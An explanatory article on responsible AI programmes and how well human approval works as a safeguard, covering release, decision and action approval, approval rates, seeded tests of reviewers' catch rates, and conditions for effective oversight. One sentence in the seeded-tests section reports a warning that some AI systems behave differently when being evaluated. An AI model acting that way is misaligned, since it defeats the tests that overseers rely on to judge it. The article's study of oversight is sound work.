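# Responsible AI programmes and the limits of human approval as a safeguard in companies

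## Responsible AI programmes and the three kinds of approval in them

A responsible AI programme is the set of policies, roles, reviews, metrics and tools an organisation uses to try to keep its use of artificial intelligence lawful, fair and safe. Banks, insurers, employers and software firms run such programmes, as do companies that build AI models. Gartner's consultancy guide *How to Build a Responsible AI Program in a Large Organization* describes the work as combining ethical principles with governance structures (who decides what) and compliance with laws and industry standards.

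Responsible AI programmes rely at several points on approval-based oversight, a safeguard in which a person must consent before the company releases a system, uses an output or lets software carry out an action. For example, a committee agrees that a system may go live, a claims handler confirms what the software recommends, or an engineer lets a coding tool run a command. Critics argue that this consent often protects nobody, because the person who gives it lacks the attention, information, skill, time or authority to catch errors. This criticism applies more to some approvals than to others, so it helps to know first where each approval occurs.

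### What a programme consists of

A responsible AI programme usually starts with principles such as fairness and transparency, which do little by themselves. A policy turns them into rules about which uses the company forbids, who may buy a tool and how a team asks for an exception. An inventory lists the AI systems in use and who owns each one, because the company can't review systems it doesn't know about. The company then sorts the systems into risk tiers, so that a tool for summarising meetings gets a short form and a tool for rejecting insurance claims gets a full review. For the higher tiers, a team writes an impact assessment that describes whom the system could affect and how badly. A review committee, often with members from legal, security, data science and the business side, reads it and decides. Documentation records the data, the tests, the known limits and the decisions. After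 launch, staff monitor how the system performs and follow an incident procedure that covers whom to alert, how to switch the system off and what to tell the people it has harmed.

Companies usually draw on existing frameworks for these programmes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that follows NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets up governance, maps the context and possible harms of each system, measures the risks, and manages them in order of priority. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from two international standards bodies, requires an organisation to establish, run and keep improving a management system for AI (ISO/IEC, 2023).

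ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than the NIST framework. NIST states that its actions are not a checklist, and it is now revising the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of reference controls, and a company must justify in writing each one it leaves out. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and adds a note that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume. Human approval is a control under this definition, so the note applies to it.

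Industries add their own layers. In February 2026 a partnership headed by the US Treasury, with executives from over 100 financial institutions, finished a version of the NIST framework for finance. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* counts 230 controls in it, all voluntary, with insurers among the intended users. Incident handling is less settled. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guidance for AI, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants at the preparatory workshop: failures of AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database.)

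### One claims tool, from proposal to daily use

A hypothetical home insurer has 20 claims handlers. The head of claims files a proposal for software that compares the claim form, photographs and repair estimate with the policy, then recommends paying the claim, rejecting it or sending it to an investigator. The responsible AI team adds the tool to the inventory and puts it in the top risk tier, because a wrong rejection can leave a family paying for roof repairs that its insurance should have covered.

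The team then does an impact assessment, which under ISO/IEC 42001 must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The team notes that busy handlers may treat a recommendation as a final decision. Data scientists run the tool on 10,000 old claims and find that it disagrees with experienced handlers on 4% of them.

All of this goes to the review committee, which agrees to a launch. This is release approval, which means consent to put a system or use case into service, usually from a committee or a risk function. Both frameworks provide for it. NIST has an early go/no-go decision once a team understands the context, and a later decision on whether deployment should proceed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designated management to approve the plan for treating the risks and to accept any remaining risk, and the guidance includes management sign-offs among the possible conditions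 for release.

Accepting the remaining risk means approving a system that the approvers expect to make mistakes. The insurer's committee can accept the 4% because handlers will check every recommendation before it takes effect. Its approval therefore depends on approvals the handlers will give later, under conditions the committee will not see.

Decision approval is a person's sign-off on a single AI recommendation, and it begins on launch day. For example, a handler opens a claim for a damp ceiling and sees a recommendation to reject it, with two photographs and a stated reason that the damage predates the policy. She confirms or overrides the recommendation. ISO/IEC 42001 also describes this kind of approval in its guidance on responsible use, which says that human reviewers check the outputs and have authority to override them.

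Six months later the vendor adds an agent. Once the handler has confirmed a rejection, the agent proposes to look up the customer's earlier claims, change the status of the file, draft a letter, send it, and close the case. It shows a box requesting permission before each step. The handler is now giving action approval, a user's permission for one step that an AI agent proposes. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They also distinguish access control, which governs what data the software may reach, from action control, which also governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do, at the moment it acts. A handler who is right to reject the claim can still let the agent send the letter to the wrong address.

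Adding the agent should also send the whole tool back to the committee, since ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a new risk and impact assessment when someone proposes a significant change. The insurer therefore ends its first year with two release approvals. The numbers for the other two kinds of approval are very different. Suppose each handler closes 60 claims in a seven-hour day and the agent asks for five permissions per claim.

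| | Release approval | Decision approval | Action approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Review committee | Claims handler | Claims handler |
| How often | Twice in the year | 60 a day per handler, 1,200 across the firm | 300 a day per handler, 6,000 across the firm |
| Time available | Weeks to read, an hour to discuss | Seven minutes at most | Seconds, out of the same seven minutes |
| What the approver sees | Test results, averages, a list of known risks | One claim, one recommendation, the stated reason | One proposed step |
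| What stays out of view | The individual claim | Patterns across claims | Often the rest of the agent's plan |

The last two rows matter as much as the counts, because strengthening one approval does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects one in ten water-damage claims from older flats. A handler who gets two such claims a week will meet a faulty rejection about once every five weeks. It will look like an ordinary hard case, so she is very unlikely to spot the pattern. The committee could have found the pattern in the test data by breaking the results down by age of building. But no committee will notice that the photograph in a particular file shows somebody else's ceiling.

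### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of human oversight often use a different vocabulary, which describes a person's position relative to the running system. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches and intervenes when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the overall results. Usage varies, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also refers to humans "above" and "after" the loop.

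At launch, the insurer's handlers are all in the loop. A year later, the company lets the tool pay claims under £300 by itself while a team leader watches the queue and can pause payments, which puts her on the loop. The claims director, who chose the £300 limit and reads the complaint figures each quarter, is over the loop. One tool can have people in all three positions at once. Decision approval and action approval place a person in the loop, whereas release approval happens before the tool goes into use and is closer to the director's job.

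Moving people from in the loop to on the loop saves labour, but Manheim and Homewood hold that live monitoring works only where the person understands the system and can step in before the harm occurs. Their examples include automatic flight guidance, which crews may use only within set altitudes, speeds and weather, and medical infusion pumps with set dose ranges. People also monitor both continuously, but human error, miscommunication and alert fatigue can still lead to failures.

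The loop picture also neglects whether the human understands the situation. Scales that grade systems by autonomy generally borrow from the strategist John Boyd, who divided action into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In Boyd's original account, nearly all the complexity lay in orienting, or making sense of the situation. Manheim and Homewood object that the scales pass over this phase and concentrate on deciding and acting. A handler can therefore be fully in the loop, ready to act, and have little idea what she is looking at.

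### Oversight, control and approval

Companies and regulators use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, and approval is often treated as both, but the three differ. Oversight means watching, judging and correcting, control means being able to determine what happens, and approval means consenting at one moment. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight more formally. They define control as operational measures that people put in place beforehand or exercise while a system runs, and oversight as governance work plus anything done after the fact. They draw partly on research on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight means monitoring what others do.

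Control, oversight and approval can each exist without the others. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance, and nobody watches or consents while the engine runs. Near-miss reporting in a safety-critical industry is oversight alone. Investigators learn what went wrong and may prevent a repetition, but they cannot change the event, and nobody asked their permission for it. An insurer would have approval alone if its claims handlers had to click "confirm" on rejections that the software had already settled, with no reason on the screen and no working way to refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe jobs of this type, in which a person ticks a box and the design leaves no room for their judgment.

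The three kinds overlap, and the labels depend partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. A factory line with human quality inspectors can count as an automated line under outside oversight, or as a single system with people in its loop. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice as a management decision. That leaves some room for abuse, since a company could call the same inspector a control in one document and oversight in another without anyone checking how many defects he finds. Oversight that aims to prevent harm also needs control. A red team (people who attack a system to expose its faults) may discover before launch that the claims tool approves forged invoices, but this helps only if somebody can then fix the tool or keep it off the market.

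### The critique in four premises

The case against relying on sign-off runs as follows.

1. Approval protects people only if the reviewer catches errors.
2. Repeated requests wear down the reviewer's attention.
3. Reviewers come to defer to the machine, and lose the skill they would need to contradict it.
4. Organisations reward throughput, so careful reviewing costs the reviewer something.

From these the critics conclude that human approval, as companies usually arrange it, lets through many of the errors it exists to stop.

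The opening premise is close to a matter of definition, and Manheim and Homewood's measure makes it precise by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the insurer's handlers look at every rejection, recognise 40% of the wrong ones, and get 90% of those put right. The product is 1 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so 64% of the wrong rejections still reach the customer, now with a human signature on them. The signature can also establish who is accountable, which some legal rules demand. But the premise is only about protection, and accountability after the fact does not pay for the customer's roof.

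The other three premises are claims about how people and firms behave, and evidence could overturn any of them. They also matter for different approvals. Repetition is unlikely to wear out a committee that meets twice in a year about the claims tool, but it might well wear out a handler who faces 300 permission boxes a day. Deference is the main worry for decision approval, where the machine offers an answer before the person forms one. Pressure for throughput can affect everyone, including the committee, when the company has already given investors a launch date. Richard Benjamins of Telefónica, one of the experts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, made a similar point: even a mature programme may not act on a failure it has detected, especially when the failure is good for business.

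Any one of premises two to four can reduce detection by itself, and fixing one may leave the others in place. An insurer that halves the number of permission boxes, for example, does not help a handler who can no longer tell old damp from new. The argument does not show that human approval must fail. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, skill atrophy and organisational incentives among the ways supervision breaks down, but they also think that a well-designed system with a person in the loop can provide effective control. They hold that a company must show that its own arrangement works, not just that a human is involved.

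## What responsible AI programmes measure and what they leave out

To show that its human approval works, a company needs to know the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer rejects. Researchers have proposed hundreds of metrics for the fairness or privacy of AI systems, consultancies grade whole responsible AI programmes on maturity scales, and large technology firms publish yearly counts of their reviews. Most of these figures measure the system or the procedures around it, and very few measure how well the reviewer performs.

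### Measures in research papers

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by ethical principle. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. Seven other principles, including responsibility and dignity, share about a tenth.

The team also recorded which part of an AI system each measure examines. The model itself comes first with 57.3%, followed by its output with 42.6%. Only 25.4% of the measures look at the interaction between the output and its users, and 16.2% look at the data. (These shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts.)

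Demographic parity, a typical fairness measure, requires a system to give favourable results to different groups at equal rates. Suppose an employer's screening tool handles applications from 400 men and 200 women, and shortlists 100 of the men (25%) and 36 of the women (18%). The rates differ by seven percentage points, so the tool fails. Exact parity is rare, so many practitioners use a rule of thumb that the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Here the ratio is 18/25, or 72%, so the tool fails that test as well. Shortlisting four more women would raise their rate to 20% and the ratio to the required 80%.

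Demographic parity takes no account of whether the right people are on the shortlist. The employer could choose the four women at random and the tool would still pass. If the employer calculates parity from the tool's output, the result also doesn't show whether the recruiter who is supposed to check the tool's work reads every application or none. Most fairness measures have this limitation, since 87.5% of them assess the model or its output.

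A measure is also hard to use if nobody knows which results should cause alarm. Only 26.9% of the 791 measures have an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that give one discuss where the threshold should be. Rismani and colleagues also found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

Some measures also have mathematical faults. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier tests of fairness metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, jobs or scientific papers. Some metrics return no score because they divide by zero. Others have a nominal range of 0 (fairest) to 1 (unfairest) but can only reach values between, for example, 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 from such a metric looks middling but is close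 to the worst possible. Others stay near 0 however unfair the recommendations are. The findings cover only recommender systems, and the team has published corrected versions of several metrics. Even so, a review committee that doesn't know a metric's real range may approve an unfair system because its score looks good.

The measures of user interaction come closer to human oversight. They include nearly all the trust measures, and many are questionnaires in which people rate how far they trust or understand a system. These ratings are weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches the system's errors. A claims handler who trusts the software completely will score high on a trust scale but may also confirm every wrong rejection.

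Two behavioural measures in the inventory come closer still. An acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that users follow. A decision threshold shift is the change in how much evidence a person requires after the software makes a recommendation. For example, a handler who normally rejects a claim only when she is 80% sure that the damage is old might reject it at 60% when the software recommends rejection. Rismani and colleagues treat both measures as signs that users may rely too much on the system. But neither can be used to tell good reliance from bad unless someone also knows which suggestions were right.

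The inventory covers research papers and is not an audit of companies. The database searches covered papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and the collection closed in February 2024, so the inventory mostly predates the AI agents that now prompt their users for permission. Companies may also use measures that never appear in a computing journal.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build responsible AI into running systems. MLOps is the engineering work of deploying and maintaining machine-learning models. The studies focus most on accountability and auditability, and relatively little on human oversight. Many acknowledge that people should review outputs, but fewer explain how to assign that responsibility, and fewer evaluate how people and AI work together in operation.

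Technical measurement is much further along. One system in the review monitors incoming data for drift, a change that can make a model less accurate. Its developers report that it detects drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. Engineers can measure this by introducing a change and timing the response. The same test would work on a human reviewer, though it takes more preparation.

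Two of the review's authors screened the candidate studies and often disagreed about which ones belonged. At the full-text stage, their agreement was 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion. Their disagreement is a weakness of the review, but it also gives some idea of how much two reviewers can differ on borderline items, even when they are specialists applying written criteria and have time to read each case.

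### What companies report

The developers of the largest AI models publish test results with each release, but few of those results are on shared safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, compared the results reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on shared benchmarks for mathematics, science and programming. The report's table for safety and responsible AI benchmarks is mostly empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of them.

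Stanford HAI notes that the developers run internal evaluations and attack their own systems to find faults, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Comparison is also difficult because a fairness test that suits a hiring tool may be useless for a medical one.

Stanford HAI lists human oversight as one of the dimensions of responsible AI and defines it to include the ability to challenge, appeal or override a decision. Its example is an employer that has a person review every adverse decision by a screening tool. Such a requirement ensures that someone reviews these decisions, but not that the reviewer catches mistakes, and neither the benchmark tables nor the survey of organisations includes a figure for how often reviewers do.

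Incident counts do not fill the gap, although they record errors that got past every safeguard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors work largely from news reports, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, so a wrongly rejected insurance claim for a damp ceiling is unlikely to appear. The count also cannot show what share of errors human reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many they stop.

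For companies that use AI, as opposed to building models, most of the evidence comes from surveys. The best-known measure is a maturity score. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on about 500 organisations, which the consultancy surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026. The average was 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 a year earlier. (Stanford HAI uses the same survey and dates the 2.3 to 2025.)

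The levels record how far a company has put its practices in place:

| Level | State of the programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company has developed foundational practices |
| 2 | It is integrating them into the organisation |
| 3 | All the necessary practices are in place |
| 4 | A comprehensive and proactive programme is fully operational |

In the previous round, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* described the average organisation as still integrating practices such as defined key risk indicators, data quality guidelines and incident response plans. An insurer could climb this scale without getting better at reviewing decisions. It could require a handler to check every rejection, train the handlers, appoint an owner for the process and log each decision. These are sensible steps, and a company that took them might well rate itself at level 3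 while its handlers caught only one wrong rejection in ten.

The surveys behind the rise from 2.0 to 2.3 are not fully comparable. The earlier one had more than 750 respondents and assessed four dimensions, while the later one had about 500 and added a fifth, on the control of AI agents. Different respondents could account for some of the change, but the new dimension probably lowered the later average, because agent controls are among the weakest areas, with only about 30% of organisations at level 3 or above. Respondents had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so many were grading work close to their own.

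Companies with clear ownership of responsible AI have higher maturity scores. Those that assign responsibility to a specialised AI governance role or to internal audit and ethics teams average 2.6, while those with no accountable function average 1.8. The gap is partly built into the measure, since one would expect a maturity model to reward clear accountability. McKinsey also finds higher maturity and larger financial benefits among organisations that invest $25 million or more in responsible AI, and concludes that the spending helps create the value. It may, but companies that can spend that much are likely to be large and well run in other ways, which could also explain the results.

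Even simple survey figures can change as people repeat them. A summary page in the AI Index states that AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan repeats that number as evidence of a maturing profession. The survey data in the same chapter of the AI Index instead show that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%, which is probably where the 17% figure came from.

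The survey's incident figures are less encouraging than its maturity scores. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share rating their response as excellent fell from 28% in the earlier round to 18% in the later one. But only 8% of organisations, about 40 of the 500, reported an incident, so the 18% represents roughly seven companies and the decline could easily be noise.

Companies' priorities also differ from those of the researchers. Fairness dominates the research measures, yet only 30% of the surveyed organisations consider equity and fairness a relevant AI risk, and 22% say they are actively mitigating it. Inaccuracy ranks first, with 74% considering it relevant and 71% saying they are mitigating it. For unintended actions by autonomous systems, which the survey included for the first time, the figures are 44% and 29%. Of these risks, human approval most directly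 addresses inaccuracy and unintended actions. A respondent whose company relies on staff to check outputs could reasonably answer that it is mitigating inaccuracy, whether or not the checks find any errors.

The consultancy BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review reached a less favourable conclusion in a 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents. The share implementing responsible AI had risen from 52% in 2022 to 85%, but the share with fully mature programmes had risen only from 16% to 25%. BCG describes many programmes as superficial because companies had rushed out policies and training, while testing and evaluation were often underdeveloped or missing. It recommends combining automated tests that flag anomalies with well-designed human oversight, in which people judge context and intention. This advice assumes that people are good at making those judgements, but neither BCG nor McKinsey reports a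 catch rate for human reviewers.

Large technology companies' own reports are more specific about activity. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of these cases involved AI agents. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. In 2025 its red team carried out over 100 operations, and its security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions.

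These counts are useful because they show that release approval at Microsoft is a real process with staff and a steady flow of cases, and a sudden fall from 2,500 reviews to 500 would be a warning. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page, the central process is meant to verify that teams have dealt with the risks before release. But a count of completed reviews doesn't measure how often the process achieves this, since the total rises by ten whether a reviewer approves ten flawed products or sends them all back.

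Microsoft also supplies other companies with products for overseeing AI agents, including tests of whether an agent selects the right software tool and uses it accurately. Another product lets administrators require human approval before sensitive or irreversible actions. A company that requires this approval still has to find out how well the people giving it make decisions.

Google's latest announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), describes governance in several layers, from early research to monitoring after launch, and a testing strategy that combines human expertise with automation. The announcement itself gives no figures for reviews, refusals or errors caught.

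Some companies measure their reviewers. Many insurers have supervisors re-read a sample of claim files, and some firms may run much better checks that they keep private. But customers and regulators who rely on published figures will mostly learn that a company has a process and how often it uses it.

### Why an approval rate reveals little

Most systems that ask for human approval already log the answers, so the easiest figure to produce is the approval rate, the share of reviewed items that a reviewer approves. When harmful items are rare, this rate barely distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones.

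Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are sound. Two reviewers each have a false rejection rate of 2%, so each wrongly rejects 198 sound requests. One is careful and catches 90% of the harmful requests, while the other is careless and catches 10%. A third reviewer also catches 10% but wrongly rejects 278 sound requests (2.8%).

| | Careful | Careless | Careless and fussy |
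|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Sound requests rejected | 198 | 198 | 278 |
| Total approved | 9,712 | 9,792 | 9,712 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.1% |

The careless reviewer approves nine times as many harmful requests as the careful one, yet their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. The fussy reviewer does as much damage as the careless one but has exactly the same approval rate as the careful one.

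The general formula shows why. Let b be the harmful share of all items, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. The reviewer correctly rejects a share bc of all items and wrongly rejects a share (1 − b)f. Everything else goes through, so:

approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f

The approval rate depends on the catch rate multiplied by b, so when b is 1%, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The false rejection rate is multiplied by 0.99, so raising it from 2% to 3% lowers the approval rate by about the same amount.

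The approval rate is more informative when errors are common. If 20% of requests were harmful, the careful reviewer would approve 80.4% and the careless one 96.4%, and any manager would notice the difference. But a company should not run a system that goes wrong that often. As the software improves and b falls, the reviewer has fewer harmful requests to find, and the approval rate becomes a worse measure of how carefully they check.

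An approval rate can still reveal some bad reviewing. A reviewer can't catch more harmful requests than she rejects, so her catch rate is at most the rejection rate divided by the share of requests that are harmful. If 1% of requests are harmful and she rejects only 0.2% of all requests, she catches at most 20% of the harmful ones. An approval rate near 100% is therefore a good reason to investigate, provided the company has a decent estimate of how many requests are harmful. In this example, an approval rate of 97% wouldn't show whether she catches harmful requests, because all her rejections could be of harmless ones.

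Checking whether rejections were correct helps somewhat. Of the careful reviewer's 288 rejections, 90 (31%) are correct, compared with 10 of the careless reviewer's 208 (about 5%). A supervisor who re-reads a few dozen from each will probably see the difference, but she can't calculate a catch rate unless she knows how many harmful items were approved.

She could learn that by re-examining a random sample of approved items. She would find about one harmful request in 1,000 of the careful reviewer's approvals and about nine in 1,000 of the careless reviewer's. This method is sound, and it finds real errors, some of which the company can still put right. But it is slow, because almost everything in the sample is fine. It also depends on the supervisor noticing what the reviewer missed, and she may be just as tired and just as inclined to defer to the software.

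### Seeded tests

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly. The company plants items it knows to be bad among the real ones and counts how many of the planted items the reviewer rejects.

Airport security offers a precedent. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb, so their ordinary results show very little about whether they would spot one. "Threat image projection" software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictitious and records a hit, and if she lets it pass, the software records a miss. The airport can then measure its detection rate without anyone carrying a weapon through the building, and the screener practises recognising threats she might otherwise never see at work.

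The hypothetical home insurer, with its 20 claims handlers, could run a similar test. It would prepare 200 claims that it ought to pay, attach a recommendation to reject each one, and mix them into the handlers' queues over a month. If the handlers override 40 of the recommendations and confirm the other 160, the estimated catch rate is 40/200, or 20%.

Because 200 is only a sample, the estimate comes with a margin of error. The usual formula for a 95% interval, where p is the estimated rate and n is the number of seeds, gives

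1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.055

The catch rate is therefore 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. The insurer can't tell from this evidence whether the true rate is 16% or 24%, but it can rule out 50% or higher. If the review committee approved the tool because it believed handlers would find most of the tool's mistakes, it should reconsider that decision.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many seeds, so the insurer would need about 800 to get within three points. Results for individual handlers are much less precise. With 200 seeds among 20 people, each handler gets ten, and one who catches two could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The test is therefore much better at assessing the arrangement as a whole than at ranking staff. The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent. If many seeds are near copies of one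 claim, a handler who misses the first will tend to miss the others, and the real uncertainty is larger than 5.5 points.

A catch rate alone is easy to inflate. A handler who overrides every recommendation to reject will catch all 200 seeds but also pay every fraudulent claim in the queue. The insurer therefore also needs the false rejection rate, which here means the share of correct recommendations that handlers override. It can estimate this by adding claims it knows the software judged correctly, or by having experienced staff re-read a sample of the overrides.

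The seeded claims take little of the handlers' time. At seven minutes each, 200 of them take about 23 hours in total, or 70 minutes per handler over the month. Preparing them takes longer, because each needs a plausible claim form, photographs, a repair estimate and a policy that fit together, and at least one expert has to confirm the right answer. If each takes an hour to prepare, that is 200 hours of skilled work, and the insurer can't reuse the same files for long because handlers will remember them.

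Errors are also harder to define in insurance claims than in baggage screening. A gun in a suitcase is clearly a threat, but two experienced claims handlers may honestly disagree about whether a damp patch predates the policy. Seeding only obvious errors will inflate the insurer's catch rate, but if it includes borderline cases, some of the "misses" will be reasonable judgments. One practical answer is to have several experts judge each seed independently, keep those on which they agree, and report results separately by difficulty. This adds to the cost, and dividing the 200 cases into smaller groups widens the margin of error for each.

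Seeds can also only represent errors that somebody has thought of. If the tool wrongly rejects claims from older flats and nobody at the company knows, no seed will test for that. A good result therefore applies only to the kinds of mistakes in the test set. Near misses, complaints and successful appeals can supply ideas for new seeds, which is a reason to link the test to the incident records the programme already keeps.

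Seeded tests can cause real harm, because the reviewer will approve some of the bad items. The insurer must make sure that confirming a seeded rejection doesn't send a letter to a real customer. The stakes can be higher with an AI agent. A seeded permission box might propose deleting a folder of customer records, and the company has to intercept the command after the user clicks "allow" and before it runs.

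Seeds may also change how people review. In the example with 10,000 requests and 100 harmful ones, adding 200 harmful seeds triples the number of harmful requests and raises their share from 1% to about 3%. Reviewers who find harmful requests more often may look harder, in which case the measured catch rate will be higher than on a day without seeds. Zweifel-Keegan reports a similar warning from Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution that some AI systems behave differently when they are being evaluated. A company can reduce the effect by spreading the seeds thinly over several months, though it then waits longer for a result. It could also keep the seeds permanently and treat the extra alertness as a benefit.

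Staff may resent the method, particularly if it is introduced without warning, but an insurer can tell handlers that some claims are tests without saying which. How the insurer uses the results matters even more. If a missed seed leads to a reprimand, handlers have good reason to put their effort into spotting tests and warning each other about them. They will be more willing to cooperate if the insurer uses the results to decide whether to reduce the queue, improve the screen or restrict the tool. This is also the better use of the data, because ten seeds reveal little about one person.

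Seeding works best for action approval, because the requests are short and plentiful. It is harder for decision approval, for the reasons above, but still manageable. It is almost useless for release approval at the insurer, because a committee that makes two decisions a year can't produce a meaningful catch rate. A company on Microsoft's scale, with thousands of release reviews a year, could slip in a few proposals with known flaws, although each would need a convincing file of test results and documentation. A small committee would do better to write down, when it approves a tool, which errors it expects and how many, then compare that forecast with what the tool did over the next six months.

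## What a reviewer needs for approval to count as oversight

A seeded test may show that a company's reviewers catch only one bad decision in five, but it won't show why. The reviewers may lack a document they need, the training to understand it, or a working way to refuse. Researchers have listed the conditions under which a reviewer can protect people, and courts and regulators have had to make a related distinction between a real review and a formality.

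### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They name four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't give her this power. A working button that would halt a whole factory does, however reluctant she is to press it.
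- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours without incident may lose this, because her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

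According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. They also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make her morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who lacks power or knowledge therefore bears little responsibility for what she signs, and people in that position seem to feel this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

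The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, so they don't show how often real reviewers meet them. They are also vague. A reviewer needs "sufficient" knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool. This is reasonable in a definition, but it lets a company declare its own reviewers' knowledge sufficient. A company is less likely to fool itself if it asks narrower questions about the reviewer's evidence, competence, time, authority and protection from penalty.

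### Five questions about one refused loan

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies to a bank for £12,000 to replace his van. The bank's software reads his statements and recommends refusing the loan because his income looks too low. It has missed the account his largest customer pays into, but the tax return he uploaded shows the correct income. A loan officer must confirm or override the recommendation. If she has everything she needs, she compares the two figures, finds the missing account and approves the loan. Each version below takes away only one of the things she needs.

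The reviewer needs evidence that could show her the recommendation is wrong. Her screen shows a credit score and the words "insufficient income", but not the tax return. Her skill and authority don't help, because nothing she can see contradicts the recommendation. A fuller explanation might not help either. "Income 35% below the minimum for this loan" would accurately describe the software's calculation, but she still couldn't tell from it that an account was missing.

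A reviewer needs competence in the kind of case she is approving. For example, a reviewer who has never assessed a sole trader may have the tax return on her screen and notice that two income figures differ, but assume that the software has deducted business costs.

**Time.** The reviewer knows what to look for, but she has six minutes to check 60 pages of statements, and a proper comparison takes 20 minutes. She reads the summary page and confirms. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can also remove the power to act, which would happen here if the bank's system closed every file after ten minutes and recorded it as confirmed.

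A reviewer needs the **authority** to change the decision. Suppose she finds an account missing from the software's data and clicks "override" on a refusal. The file goes to a credit-risk team, which restores the refusal unless the score improves. The score can't improve, because the software still doesn't have the account's data. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a "pseudo-option".

**Protection.** Her override would stand, but the bank would count it against her if the electrician later defaulted. Nobody counts the good customers she turns away, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Confirming the refusal is therefore always safer for her. Even having to write a report after each override can have this effect, if she fears she couldn't justify her decision.

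In all five versions the electrician gets the same refusal letter, and the bank's records show that a qualified person reviewed his application. The bank can find out which version it is running without asking its staff whether they feel empowered:

| What the reviewer needs | Question for the bank | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Can she see the applicant's documents as well as the software's conclusion? | Her screen for ten recent refusals |
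| Competence | Can she recognise the software's known errors? | Her results on old files with established mistakes |
| Time | How long does a proper check take, and how long does she get? | Timed reviews by experienced staff, set against the daily quota |
| Authority | Does her override stand? | The share of overrides that someone later reversed, and why |
| Protection | Does an override cost her more than a confirmation? | Targets, bonus rules and the appraisals of staff who override |

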